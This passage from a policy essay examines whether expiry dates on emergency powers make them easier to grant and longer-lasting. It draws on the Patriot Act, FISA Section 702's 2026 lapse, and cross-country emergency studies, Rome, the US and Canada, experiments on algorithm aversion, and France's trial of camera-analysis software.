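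Time limits can also help a bill pass by making it eligible for an easier procedure. The expiry dates that held down the official cost of the 2017 tax cuts also let the bill qualify for budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. As Underhill and Ayres point out, it received no Democratic votes in the Senate, so the expiry dates helped it pass without winning over any Democrats there. Grants of emergency power seldom have to meet a budget rule of this kind, so any effect Fagan and Bilgel measured may not fully carry over to them.

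The estimate from Congress may simply be wrong. Given the instrument, I think the experiment is better evidence on opinion, but neither study is good evidence on how often officials obtain emergency powers.

### The Patriot Act's expiry dates

The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in October 2001, is the usual example of sunsets winning votes for a law. Underhill and Ayres quote the writer Chris Mooney, who thought the Bush administration might have preferred to do without the sunsets, but that they "helped get the laws through Congress". It is less clear that the Act needed the help, since the Senate passed it 98 to 1 and the House 357 to 66. The sunsets probably made the Act quicker to pass or broader, or reassured uneasy supporters.

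Sixteen of the Act's surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. In the 2006 renewal, Congress made fourteen of them permanent and gave new expiry dates to the other two, which covered wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and court orders for business records. Anyone who accepted the sunsets in 2001 as a promise that the powers would end after four years was wrong about all sixteen. The exposure formula doesn't account for renewals that make powers permanent, because it treats every renewal as one more term of the same length.

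Congress extended the two remaining provisions several times, then let them lapse on 1 June 2015. It restored them the next day with the USA Freedom Act, which also ended the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Edward Snowden's leaks two years earlier had created much of the pressure for that reform, and the expiry date forced Congress to deal with the issue, as defenders of sunsets hope it will.

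The two provisions lapsed again on 15 March 2020. The Senate took up a renewal bill that May (Brookings, *A key intelligence law expires in April*), but the two chambers never agreed on a final text, so the provisions did eventually expire, after more than eighteen years. Agencies could still use them in investigations that had begun before the lapse.

Sunsets have also disappointed the states. By the early 1980s, thirty-six states had adopted laws that would close government agencies unless a review justified keeping them. Underhill and Ayres cite a 1990 survey by Richard Kearney, which found that twelve states had given up the reviews. The reasons included cost, heavy lobbying, and fewer agency closures than expected.

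### War powers without a sunset

The Patriot Act shows that temporary powers can last, but a fairer test is to compare them with powers that have no end date. *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) compares the 2001 and 2002 authorisations for the use of military force, which had no sunset, with Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which has had one since 2008.

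Lauenroth's argument is mostly about what happens when Congress does nothing. A permanent power continues, and Congress needs a veto-proof majority to end it against the president's wishes, as with national emergencies. A temporary power expires unless both chambers renew it, so the president has to come to Congress and explain why it is still useful. He thinks this matters especially in national security, where courts defer to the executive, members of Congress avoid risky votes and much of the relevant information is secret.

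The war authorisations fit his account. The Obama administration relied on the 2001 authorisation, which Congress had aimed at those responsible for the September 11 attacks, to fight Islamic State. Lauenroth cites the view that this was a last resort, because Congress would not pass anything more suitable. Congress did not repeal the 2002 authorisation, which concerned Saddam Hussein's Iraq, until December 2025. Even a sunset that is often renewed reduces exposure when the alternative is a permanent power that lasts this long.

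Lauenroth also dismisses the worry that temporary laws encourage legislators to overreach, because he thinks it mistakes correlation for cause. He has a point, since neither of the two studies above establishes that sunsets cause more grants of power. But his own argument has the same weakness. He claims that sunsets "almost certainly" would have produced a narrower war authorisation, but his evidence is three statutes, and a war authorisation and a surveillance programme differ in many ways besides their expiry dates.

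It is also unclear how much the Section 702 deadlines achieved. The law lets intelligence agencies require US companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, without a court order for each target. This also collects some Americans' messages, which the FBI can search without a warrant. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a report by the anoni.net community, FBI statistics show such searches falling from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Congress tightened the rules when it renewed the law in April 2024, partly by writing the FBI's existing approval procedures into statute. Some of the fall may therefore be due more to the FBI, or to the scandals that embarrassed it, than to the deadline.

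### What happened to Section 702 in 2026

Until 2026, Section 702 looked like a power that Congress would always renew. Congress extended it at least six times, for terms ranging from days to six years. According to Lauenroth, the April 2024 renewal came in the early hours after the law had expired.

The next deadline was 20 April 2026. After a Republican attempt at a five-year extension failed, Congress moved the date by ten days, as Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reported. A 45-day extension followed. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 to renew the law until 2029, but on 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

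Negotiators still hoped for another short extension when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told CNN that the two parties had been "on the cusp" of a deal until then (Grayer, Kim and DeChalus, 2026, *FISA*). The law expired on 12 June, the first missed deadline in nearly two decades (Shutt, *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*).

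Collection continued after Section 702 lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the statute keeps existing court orders and directives in force until they expire. The surveillance court reportedly approved a year of collection in March, which the Brennan Center calculates will end on 17 March 2027. Companies that refuse to cooperate still risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). In November Jay Clayton, by then director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the communications collected. He still wanted a prompt renewal, in case companies stopped complying.

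So the sunset worked as Lauenroth describes, since Congress failed to act and the authority ended. The officials in charge have had to ask for it back. But the lapse also had few immediate consequences. Members of Congress could let the deadline pass in a quarrel over an appointment partly because many of them expected collection to continue the next day. If collection had been due to end at midnight, the Senate might well have found the votes to renew the authority.

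Two senior Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, had meanwhile asked the administration to look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. When a power lapses, officials can continue the same activity on another legal basis, which a count of expired statutes would not show.

As of the latest report, on 4 December, Congress had not restored the law. Some members want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, objects that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme if Congress waited. More than two dozen advocacy groups have asked congressional leaders to keep the law out of any must-pass bill. A sunset gives legislators a second vote on a power, but that vote is worth little if refusing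 the power means voting down the defence bill. A health ministry could similarly put the renewal of its hospital order into a finance bill.

### The gap between these laws and an AI grant

None of these bills and statutes tested letting an AI system make decisions that people would otherwise make. AI plays only a minor part in the Section 702 dispute. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* reports advocacy groups' warning that AI tools make it cheaper to analyse Americans' data. Legislators might trust an expiry date on software more than one on a spy agency, since an AI system looks easy to switch off, or they might distrust the software so much that no date would reassure them. An experiment like Underhill and Ayres's, with the hospital order in place of the Medicaid bill and legislators' staff in place of online workers, would begin to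 show which is the case.

The renewal record is an even weaker guide, because the intelligence agencies have a fallback that the health ministry may lack once its engineers have moved to other jobs. If Congress does nothing before March 2027, the agencies will generally have to seek a court order for each target, under a part of the surveillance law that dates from 1978. That will be slower, but the court still exists and its lawyers know the forms.

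## Are emergency powers used more often when they are easier to invoke?

The argument about time limits assumes that officials will obtain emergency powers more often if they are easier to get. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have compared how countries declare states of emergency, and their work comes closest to testing that assumption across many countries. A state of emergency is a formal declaration that shifts power from parliament and the courts to the executive and usually suspends some civil rights. At least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2014.

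### Putting a price on a declaration

About nine in ten national constitutions contain rules for emergencies. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) converts these rules into an Index of Emergency Powers, which scores 351 current and defunct constitutions from 0 to 1. Half of the index measures how hard it is to declare an emergency, based on who may declare one, who must approve it, and which events qualify. The other half measures the powers a declaration gives the government, based on whether it may dissolve parliament, suspend rights, censor the media or seize property. The six parts of the index have equal weight because there is no accepted theory for ranking them.

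Confusingly, a high score on the cost half of the index means that an emergency is easy to declare. A constitution scores 1 if the prime minister can declare an emergency without anyone's approval and cite any threat to internal security. If parliament has to approve the declaration, the score falls to 0.67. Adding a rule that every emergency lapses after thirty days leaves the score at 0.67, because the index does not measure how long an emergency may last.

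Bjørnskov and Voigt discuss limits on how long emergencies last, including automatic expiry and Bruce Ackerman's idea that each extension should need a larger majority. They also cite data from the political scientist Linda Camp Keith, in which the share of constitutions that set a fixed period and require the legislature to approve any extension rose from just under 19 percent in 1979 to 35.9 percent. The 2024 chapter dates the later figure to 2017, but an earlier draft dates it to 2009. The index leaves out these limits on duration, so studies that rely on it can show whether governments declare more emergencies when the procedure is easy, but not whether they declare more when expiry is automatic.

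*The Determinants of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2015), the earlier draft, separates the direct political cost of a declaration, the effort of getting other people's consent, from the indirect cost, unpopularity. The index measures something close to the direct cost. An expiry date doesn't change the procedure for declaring an emergency, so it can increase the use of emergency powers only by making legislators more willing to consent or voters slower to complain. If the prime minister needs nobody's consent, it can only work through voters.

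Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, studied 79 countries with Western-style constitutions and found that governments were less likely to declare emergencies in election years, supposedly because they expected the declarations to be unpopular. A believable expiry date might ease that concern, though nobody in this line of research has tested this.

### Earthquakes and uprisings

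The most relevant study is *Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018). It found that governments declare more emergencies after natural disasters when their constitution makes it easier to do so. It found no such link after political turmoil, such as an uprising or an attempted coup.

The ease of declaring an emergency may matter most when the government could manage without a declaration. After a moderate flood, a cabinet may declare an emergency if it needs only one signature, but rely on ordinary disaster relief if it needs a parliamentary vote. A cabinet that fears being overthrown will probably declare one under either rule, and may ignore the rules altogether.

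The record of unlawful emergencies fits this explanation. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations and classed 115 of them, or 13 percent, as unlawful because the government declared the emergency improperly, broke the constitution's rules while it was in force, or kept it going past the maximum term. A working-paper version (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2021) reported that emergencies after political turmoil were more likely to be unlawful than those after natural disasters. So legal limits seem to restrain governments least in the crises where governments have most to gain from ignoring them.

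In a cyberattack on hospitals, how easy emergency powers are to invoke probably affects whether ministers use them if they treat the malware like an epidemic, but it may matter much less if they treat the attack as an assault by a hostile state.

The comparison between countries with and without constitutional emergency provisions is harder to interpret. Countries without them declare emergencies significantly more often, usually under ordinary statutes. Bjørnskov and Voigt take this as a sign that constitutional limits restrain governments, which fits the idea that governments use emergency powers more when they are easier to invoke. But the comparison is descriptive, and only about a tenth of countries have no such provisions. A declaration under a statute may also confer much less power, in which case those countries declare more emergencies of a weaker kind.

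The index leaves out statutes. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in the *Introduction* to their book *State of Emergency*, explain that governments can change statutes quickly when a crisis looms, so statutes don't really bind them. Leaving them out is reasonable for a study of constitutions, but it means the index scores the United States on a text from 1789 and ignores the 123 statutory powers that the Brennan Center counted. The health ministry's order also rests on a statute.

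Countries also don't get their constitutions at random. In the 2015 draft, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that richer countries, countries with stronger checks in normal times and countries with a recent coup gave their governments more emergency power. A country that has just been through a coup may have both permissive rules and leaders inclined to declare emergencies, so the rules need not have caused the declarations. Disaster-prone countries gave their governments less power. Since they also have more occasions to declare emergencies, this would tend to hide a link between easy rules and frequent use, which makes the 2018 result on natural disasters somewhat more convincing. That result is also easier to interpret because governments don't cause earthquakes, whereas they often provoke the unrest they declare emergencies to suppress.

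### What the pandemic added

By 10 May 2020, 99 governments had declared a state of emergency over Covid-19. The virus reached nearly every country within a few months, so *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) could compare governments facing roughly the same event. For each of 158 countries, the paper estimates the chance that a government that had not yet declared an emergency would do so on a given day.

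The benefits half of the index strongly predicted declarations. Its coefficient was 8.1 in log-odds (standard error 2.0), so a score 0.1 higher went with daily odds of declaring about 2.3 times as high (e^0.81). The coefficient on the cost half was 3.5 (standard error 3.3), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that the difficulty of declaring did not predict the wave of declarations.

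That reading is a little too strong, because the data can't rule out a large effect. The 95 percent interval for a 0.1 step towards easier rules runs from odds of declaring an emergency about a quarter lower to odds 2.7 times as high. In a second version of the model, which lets the effect of ease differ between democracies and autocracies, the effect is significantly stronger in democracies, although the estimate for democracies alone (6.1, standard error 3.8) is not statistically significant. The paper's conclusion that the severity of the epidemic was "irrelevant" is also hard to reconcile with its own estimates, in which governments were significantly more likely to declare an emergency as recorded infections rose.

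Even if ease of invocation truly had no effect on the use of emergency powers in March 2020, we could infer little from that about ordinary crises. Few parliaments were inclined to refuse at the time, so requiring their approval did little to constrain governments.

Governments seem to use emergency powers partly because of how much those powers let them do. By analogy, a ministry would try harder to get an order that let an AI system delete files and lock staff accounts than one that only let it isolate wards. Broad powers may also last longer. Bjørnskov and Voigt report in the introduction to their book that countries take longer to return to their earlier state when the executive can gain substantially more power from an emergency. If that holds for AI grants, a time limit that makes grants broader could also make them more frequent and delay the return to the earlier state, even if the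 expiry date on the order stays the same.

### Decrees instead of declarations

Bjørnskov and Voigt also asked whether governments with strong powers to rule by decree, meaning to make law without parliament, had less need of a state of emergency. They split countries at the median on decree powers and on emergency benefits, and worked out the share in each group that had declared an emergency:

| | Weak decree powers | Strong decree powers |
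|---|---|---|
| Democracies, few emergency benefits | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| Democracies, many emergency benefits | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Autocracies, few emergency benefits | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Autocracies, many emergency benefits | 0.57 | 0.20 |

In three of the four rows, governments with strong decree powers declared fewer emergencies, as one would expect if decrees are a substitute for emergency declarations. Among autocracies with few emergency benefits, those with strong decree powers declared more, and the study doesn't explain why. The table also qualifies the main finding, because the size of the emergency benefits made no difference among democracies with weak decree powers.

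Argentina and India show how governments can use decrees instead of formally declaring an emergency. President Fernández of Argentina issued some 50 emergency decrees without declaring a state of emergency, and India's government imposed a strict national lockdown by executive order without involving parliament. Past governments in both countries had badly misused emergency powers, and Bjørnskov and Voigt suggest that this made a formal declaration too unpopular.

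A count of formal emergency grants can miss a shift to ordinary law, as it could with surveillance under Section 702. If a country required a parliamentary vote for emergency orders, for example, the number of formal orders for hospital AI might fall by half while the ministry put the same system in charge through an ordinary network security regulation. That regulation would probably have no expiry date, so the country could end up with fewer emergency grants and more delegation.

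Rules that make emergency powers harder to invoke can also lead governments to break the law. In the study of 853 declarations, emergencies were more likely to be unlawful where a second legislative chamber had to approve them. This may be partly because a constitution with more requirements gives a government more to violate. But permissive rules don't seem to keep governments within the law either. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that more permissive emergency provisions and a better rule of law both raised the risk of unlawful behaviour during the pandemic. Unlawful emergencies were also substantially more likely among democracies, whereas autocracies had been the more frequent offenders in the earlier data. Perhaps democracies that normally obey their constitutions were unused to operating under emergency rules, or had courts and journalists who noticed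 the violations. Little of this resembles the openly admitted illegality that Oren Gross recommends, because a government that breaks emergency law usually claims to be following it.

In their pandemic study, Bjørnskov and Voigt recommend that constitutions allow states of emergency only for a limited, clearly stated time, but they did not test whether such limits make emergencies more frequent. Comparing three institutions with very different safeguards gives a rough check.

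### Rome: a short term and frequent use

In Republican Rome, appointing a dictator was easy. The Senate would usually advise it, one of the two consuls would name the man, and the people did not normally vote. The Romans did this roughly eighty times between about 500 and 202 BC, although historians treat the record for the early years with caution because it comes from much later writers. Many of these dictators were appointed for tasks that a modern reader would not call emergencies. Some held elections while both consuls were away at war, and a few ritually hammered a nail into a temple wall, once in response to a plague.

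The six-month limit on Roman dictatorships probably helps explain why they were used so often. A consul who named a dictator put another man above himself, which he would hardly have done without an end date. The limit seems to have reassured consuls and senators so well that they used the office even for routine tasks. This is the best historical support for the claim that a short term makes a grant of power easier to obtain.

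The Roman dictatorship is much weaker support for the claim that total exposure rises. If all eighty dictators had served a full six months, they would have governed for forty years out of three hundred. The actual total was far lower, because dictators were expected by custom to resign when they had done their job, and many did so within weeks. In the earlier model's terms, the number of grants was high but the renewal probability was close to zero.

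The Romans then stopped appointing dictators for 120 years. From 121 BC the Senate responded to internal threats with what historians call its "ultimate decree", which urged the consuls to see that the state came to no harm. The decree had no fixed term, and Romans argued bitterly over what it allowed the consuls to do. Like the pandemic decrees, it let officials act without using an older, better-defined emergency power.

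When the dictatorship returned in 82 BC, it no longer had a six-month limit. A law gave Sulla, a general who had just won a civil war, the power to remake the state for as long as he saw fit. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill, and gave up the office after a year or two. Julius Caesar took a ten-year dictatorship in 46 BC and one for life in 44 BC. Both men had armies, so a six-month limit might not have stopped them. The familiar title may have made their power look more respectable than it was. But by then no living Roman could remember an ordinary dictator, so it is hard to blame the old habit of short appointments for what they did.

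### The United States: a yearly limit that takes one notice to extend

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, after a Senate committee found that four emergencies were still in force, the oldest dating from 1933. The Act cancelled the powers that rested on them. It required the president to name the statutes he was relying on, and it ended each new emergency after a year unless he gave notice of renewal. Every six months, each house was supposed to consider a vote on whether to end each emergency. Congress could also end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass without the president's signature.

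For seven years, the concurrent resolution gave Congress an easy way to end an emergency. Then in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case about the power of a single house to overturn a decision letting an immigrant stay, the Supreme Court held that Congress can alter people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. In 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. When both houses voted in 2019 to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, he vetoed the measure, and the House fell short of the two-thirds vote needed to override him. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution, about a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself.

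*Permanent Emergency*, a Temple University law-journal post, describes a general "exit problem" in emergency law: the rules cover in detail who can declare an emergency and how, but don't adequately cover how it ends. Since 2013 American presidents have started nearly two more emergencies a year than they have ended.

The rise from four open-ended emergencies in 1976 to 54 renewable ones today is not good evidence that the time limit encouraged presidents to declare more, because Congress changed the law on economic sanctions a year later. Presidents had previously based many different sanctions on a single long-running emergency. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 generally required them to declare a new emergency for each new threat, and most of the emergencies now in force support sanctions under this Act. The count therefore reflects the number of sanctions programmes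 presidents have started at least as much as their willingness to claim emergency power.

It is also unclear how much difference *Chadha* made. Congress never ended an emergency by concurrent resolution while it had the power to. That power might have made presidents more careful, but there were too few emergencies before 1983 to tell.

The yearly limit doesn't seem to have reassured anyone who was worried about the border wall, and Congress passed a resolution instead of waiting for the anniversary. The limit also places hardly any burden on the president. Its main effect may have been in 1976, when it let Congress feel that it had dealt with permanent emergencies.

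### Canada: heavy safeguards and one use

Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 replaced the War Measures Act, which governments had used to intern people in both world wars and to arrest hundreds without charge during a separatist crisis in Quebec in 1970. The new Act makes a "public order emergency" difficult to declare. The cabinet must have reasonable grounds to believe that there is a threat to the security of Canada, as defined in the intelligence service's statute, and that no other Canadian law can deal with the situation. It must consult the affected provinces and, within seven sitting days, ask both houses of Parliament to confirm the declaration. Either house can revoke it. The declaration lapses after 30 days unless it is extended, and the government must set up an inquiry within 60 days after it ends.

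No government used Canada's Emergencies Act for its first 34 years. Early in the pandemic, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau consulted the provincial premiers about invoking it, and they objected. The provinces relied on their own emergency laws, and the federal government relied on ordinary statutes such as the Quarantine Act. International IDEA's *Emergency Law Responses and the Covid-19 Pandemic* (2021) lists existing laws and the division of power between levels of government among the reasons why states choose one legal response over another. Both applied in Canada, so the Emergencies Act's safeguards can't be the only reason it went unused. Canadians still lived under emergency rules for much of 2020 and 2021, without the federal inquiry that the Act would have required.

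The first use came on 14 February 2022, after truck drivers and others protesting against Covid-19 rules had occupied the centre of Ottawa and blocked border crossings. The government let police ban certain gatherings and required banks to freeze the accounts of some participants. Trudeau stressed that the measures would be temporary and limited to particular places. He led a minority government and needed votes from another party, which the New Democrats reluctantly supplied. They said they could withdraw their support if the powers went further than necessary. The House of Commons confirmed the declaration by 185 votes to 151, and the government revoked it on 23 February, before the Senate had voted.

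Limits seem to have helped win over doubtful legislators in this case. The New Democrats may also have wanted to avoid an election, since Trudeau had hinted that he would treat the vote as a test of confidence in his government. But they said their support was conditional, so they could plausibly have refused an open-ended power.

The burden on the government grew after the powers ended. The required inquiry, led by Justice Paul Rouleau, concluded in February 2023 that the government had met the Act's threshold, though he reached that view reluctantly. But in January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the declaration was unreasonable and that some of the measures had violated constitutional rights. The Federal Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal in January 2026. Canada is thus an example of what Bjørnskov and Voigt found among democracies in the pandemic,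 where courts in countries with a strong rule of law judged emergencies unlawful.

The rulings came too late to affect the nine days of emergency powers, but they will matter to the next cabinet that considers the Act. Its lawyers will have to weigh a compulsory inquiry and two adverse judgments against alternatives such as a regulation under an ordinary statute, with no required inquiry or expiry date.

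## Temporary authority for algorithms: experiments and laws

Canada's emergency declaration gave new powers to police officers and banks, whereas the hospital order would give them to software. Psychologists have tested how a promise of control affects people by offering them an algorithm with or without the chance to correct it. France and Israel have passed temporary laws that let algorithms scan the movements or messages of large numbers of people.

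### Choosing an algorithm that can be corrected

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016; final journal version 2018) reports the best-known experiments, which tested whether people would accept a flawed algorithm if they could change its answers. In earlier work, the same researchers had found that most people were willing to rely on a forecasting algorithm they knew nothing about. After watching it make mistakes, however, people tended to prefer a human forecaster, even if they had seen the human do worse.

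In the first study, 288 people in a university lab predicted how 20 real high-school students had scored on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. The researchers told them that a statistical model's forecasts were available and were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's, with no changes allowed. Two groups could adjust the model's forecasts within limits if they chose it. A fourth group did not have to choose, and could see the model's forecasts and use them as they liked. The second study repeated the task with 816 online workers and tighter limits.

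| Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|
| Study 1: none | 32% |
| Study 1: any change to 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| Study 1: up to 10 percentiles each | 76% |
| Study 2: none | 47% |
| Study 2: up to 10 percentiles each | 71% |
| Study 2: up to 5 percentiles each | 71% |
| Study 2: up to 2 percentiles each | 68% |

Reducing the permitted change from ten percentiles to two made no detectable difference. Participants with a limit of two changed the forecasts by only 1.33 on average. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome and cared little about how much.

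This is discouraging for anyone who hopes legislators will bargain hard over safeguards. If people settle for a token override, a ministry can win consent for its hospital system by conceding almost nothing. However, participants who could adjust the model made better forecasts and earned more, because more of them relied on it. If the hospital system does outperform the engineers, a token override that overcomes their reluctance protects patients. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the algorithm is worse than the people it replaces. Participants also knew the algorithm's average error, which voters in the middle of an attack probably would not.

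An override also differs from an expiry date because it lets someone correct the system while it is running. The third study is closer to a decision about renewal. Its 818 participants made ten forecasts with an assigned method, learned how well they had done, and then chose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied, more likely to believe it forecast better than they did, and more likely to choose an algorithm for the second round. So a little control may make people more willing to renew an algorithm's authority, as well as to grant it in the first place.

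The second study's rise from 47 to about 70 percent is a factor of 1.5, close to the 60 percent increase used in the ten-crisis example. The first study's rise from 32 to 76 percent is a factor of 2.4. If a time limit multiplied emergency grants by that much, total exposure would rise once the renewal rate exceeded 76 percent. The analogy is loose, because a student's wrong forecast has much less serious consequences than a ward going offline.

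### Newer experiments with AI

The model in those studies was a fixed statistical formula. People in experiments with current AI systems show a similar preference for control, but most of these experiments omit the comparison that made the older work informative.

In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants could reject the AI's help, accept it but verify the result, or delegate fully. Across 392 trials, they chose verification 58.7 percent of the time, rejection 29.1 percent and full delegation 12.2 percent. Delegation generally rose with trust, but even in high-trust trials, participants kept control 79.3 percent of the time. Because everyone could verify, the study can't show what participants would have done without that option. Delegation could have ranged from 12 percent of trials, if all 230 verification choices had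 become rejections, to 71 percent, if they had all become full delegation. In the first case, the option to verify increases delegation, while in the second it only makes delegation more careful.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) measured two other influences on delegation. Participants delegated more when they believed the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in their own judgment, and each effect held after controlling for the other (coefficients of 1.92 and −1.54). An engineer who has lost six wards in an hour probably has little confidence left in her own judgment. She might hand over the decision whether or not she could take it back, which fits the earlier point that a time limit has the least effect in the worst crises.

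People may also not use their right to take back control. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments with collective-risk games, in which a group loses money if its members don't pay enough into a common fund. Players who handed their moves to a programmed agent kept to the target more steadily. Even when they could revise the program between games, a bad first result seemed to discourage them less than it did groups playing without agents. Yet most participants said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves, perhaps because the agents' winnings were very unequal. So someone who sticks with an agent during a game may still vote against using it again.

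### France's cameras

The three state cases below concern surveillance tools that mostly inform people, so using them generally does not amount to delegation. The cases show how governments obtain and keep temporary authority for algorithms, but they are weaker evidence of how readily governments would let an algorithm act.

Article 10 of France's law on the 2024 Olympic Games, dated 19 May 2023, let software analyse live images from security cameras and drones as an experiment until 31 March 2025. The software alerted an operator when it detected set events, such as a person in a forbidden area or a dangerously dense crowd. It could not use facial recognition. The experiment needed its own statute because ordinary French law does not allow this kind of analysis. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, later confirmed this in its *Nice* ruling, when it rejected the city's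 use of similar software at school entrances.

The end date moved even before the law existed, as an article in Revue Politique describes, and it has moved repeatedly since.

| Text | End date of the experiment |
|---|---|
| Draft that the data-protection authority reviewed | 31 December 2024 |
| First version of the government's bill | 30 June 2025 |
| Law of 19 May 2023 | 31 March 2025 |
| Transport-security bill, 2025 | 31 December 2027, struck down |
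| Law on the 2030 Winter Games | 31 December 2027 |
| "RIPOST" security law, 2026 | 31 December 2030 |

It is hard to tell whether the time limit won votes in 2023. The National Assembly passed the whole bill at first reading by 400 votes to 73, so the government could probably have lost some supporters and still passed it. A permanent power might have lost more of them, but the Assembly never voted on one.

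The time limit mattered more in court. Opposition deputies complained that an experiment for the Olympics had no reason to run six months past the closing ceremony. The Conseil constitutionnel, the court that reviews French legislation, answered in *Décision n° 2023-850 DC* (2023) that the experiment covered more than the Olympics and that Parliament had fixed its maximum length precisely. The French constitution allows experimental laws only for a limited purpose and time, so the government could not have used that form without an end date. But the court relied on other safeguards to explain why the software did not violate the right to privacy. Prefects, the state's local representatives, had to authorise each use for a month at most, and people had to remain in control throughout. The court itself added the condition that a prefect must end an authorisation as soon as the reasons for it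 disappear.

The court also required that, before making the system permanent, Parliament take account of an evaluation, including how well the software prevented disorder and how far it intruded on privacy. The court could then examine the law again.

The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (2025), published in January, found that the software detected intrusions, people moving the wrong way and dense crowds fairly well. Its results were uncertain for crowd movements, uneven for abandoned objects and guns, and very poor for fires and people who had fallen. Its alerts led to very few police interventions. The committee described the software's operational value as limited but real, and found that in its current form it did not infringe civil liberties. An opposition amendment in the Assemblée nationale cited fire alerts set off by car headlights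 and homeless people mistaken for abandoned objects. The railways' trade body, UIC, was more positive, though it too named intrusion and overcrowding as the alerts that worked well. The national rail company SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to watch them, so even a mediocre filter could be useful to it.

The committee found that the software was least useful during the Games, when police were everywhere and could see trouble without it. It also found that the software needed careful calibration and a long run to be of much use, which the short trial didn't allow. These findings help explain why the French Sénat, in its review, found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and leaned towards an extension. That was reasonable given the evidence, but it also shows how a short trial can lead to an extension, because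 shorter trials produce weaker evidence and weak evidence is a reason to continue testing.

The first attempt at an extension failed. Pauget's *Amendement n° 211 (Rect)* to a transport security bill would have moved the end date to 31 December 2027, and the deputies adopted it. The constitutional court struck it out on 24 April 2025 because it had no connection with the original bill, as the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) recalled in a later submission to the court. The deadline had passed by then, and the software lost its legal basis.

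It still did not have one in December 2025, when deputies debated a bill on the 2030 Winter Games that would revive the experiment until the end of 2027. *Amendement n° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac et al., 2025) would have deleted the clause, and *Amendement n° CL45* (Guitton, Bordes et al., 2025) would have shortened the revival by a year. The law committee of the Assemblée nationale rejected both. One speaker in the committee supported the revival but pointed out that it would end before the Games. He thought this was acceptable because experiments are not meant to go on for ever.

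The government soon sought more time through its RIPOST bill on everyday crime, which moved the end date to 31 December 2030. Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »* reports that in the debate, the Socialist senator Marie-Pierre de la Gontrie accused the government of making the system permanent by stealth. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, replied that it was only an aid for human operators facing a wall of screens. The extension dropped out of the bill for a time, and an amendment to restore it was proposed in the Assemblée nationale. The final law included the extension, and in August 2026 the constitutional court upheld almost the whole law.

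By the end of 2030, more than seven and a half years will have passed since the original law, which allowed less than two. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) explains that the software, previously limited to particular events such as matches and concerts, can now also cover buildings and public places at permanent risk. Each authorisation can last up to three months instead of one and can be renewed for as long as the threat persists. Başhoruz's *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l’essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST* (2026) reports that the transport minister named the Gare du Nord in Paris, airports and Marseille's main station as likely sites.

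La Quadrature du Net calls this a strategy of small steps. The group opposes the technology outright, but the dates support its description. Because each extension kept the experimental label, Parliament has never had to pass the test that the court set for a permanent system. Pauget's amendment would also have pushed back the deadline for the government's report from the end of 2024 to September 2027. Still, the sunset produced a frank public evaluation in a country where, according to Revue Politique, nobody had ever properly studied video surveillance. The authority also ended for at least eight months.

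The Assemblée nationale also adopted a text that would let shops use similar software against theft, as an experiment until 31 December 2027. The text has since stalled, and negotiators from the two houses kept the same idea out of the RIPOST law, so the time limit was not enough to get the idea passed.

Cameras that read number plates moved from experiment to permanent use more quickly. The police began using them in a two-year experiment in 2007, and a ministerial order made them permanent in 2009, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST, quand Nuñez attaque* (2026). The new law lets the police keep the data for a year.

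### France's network algorithms

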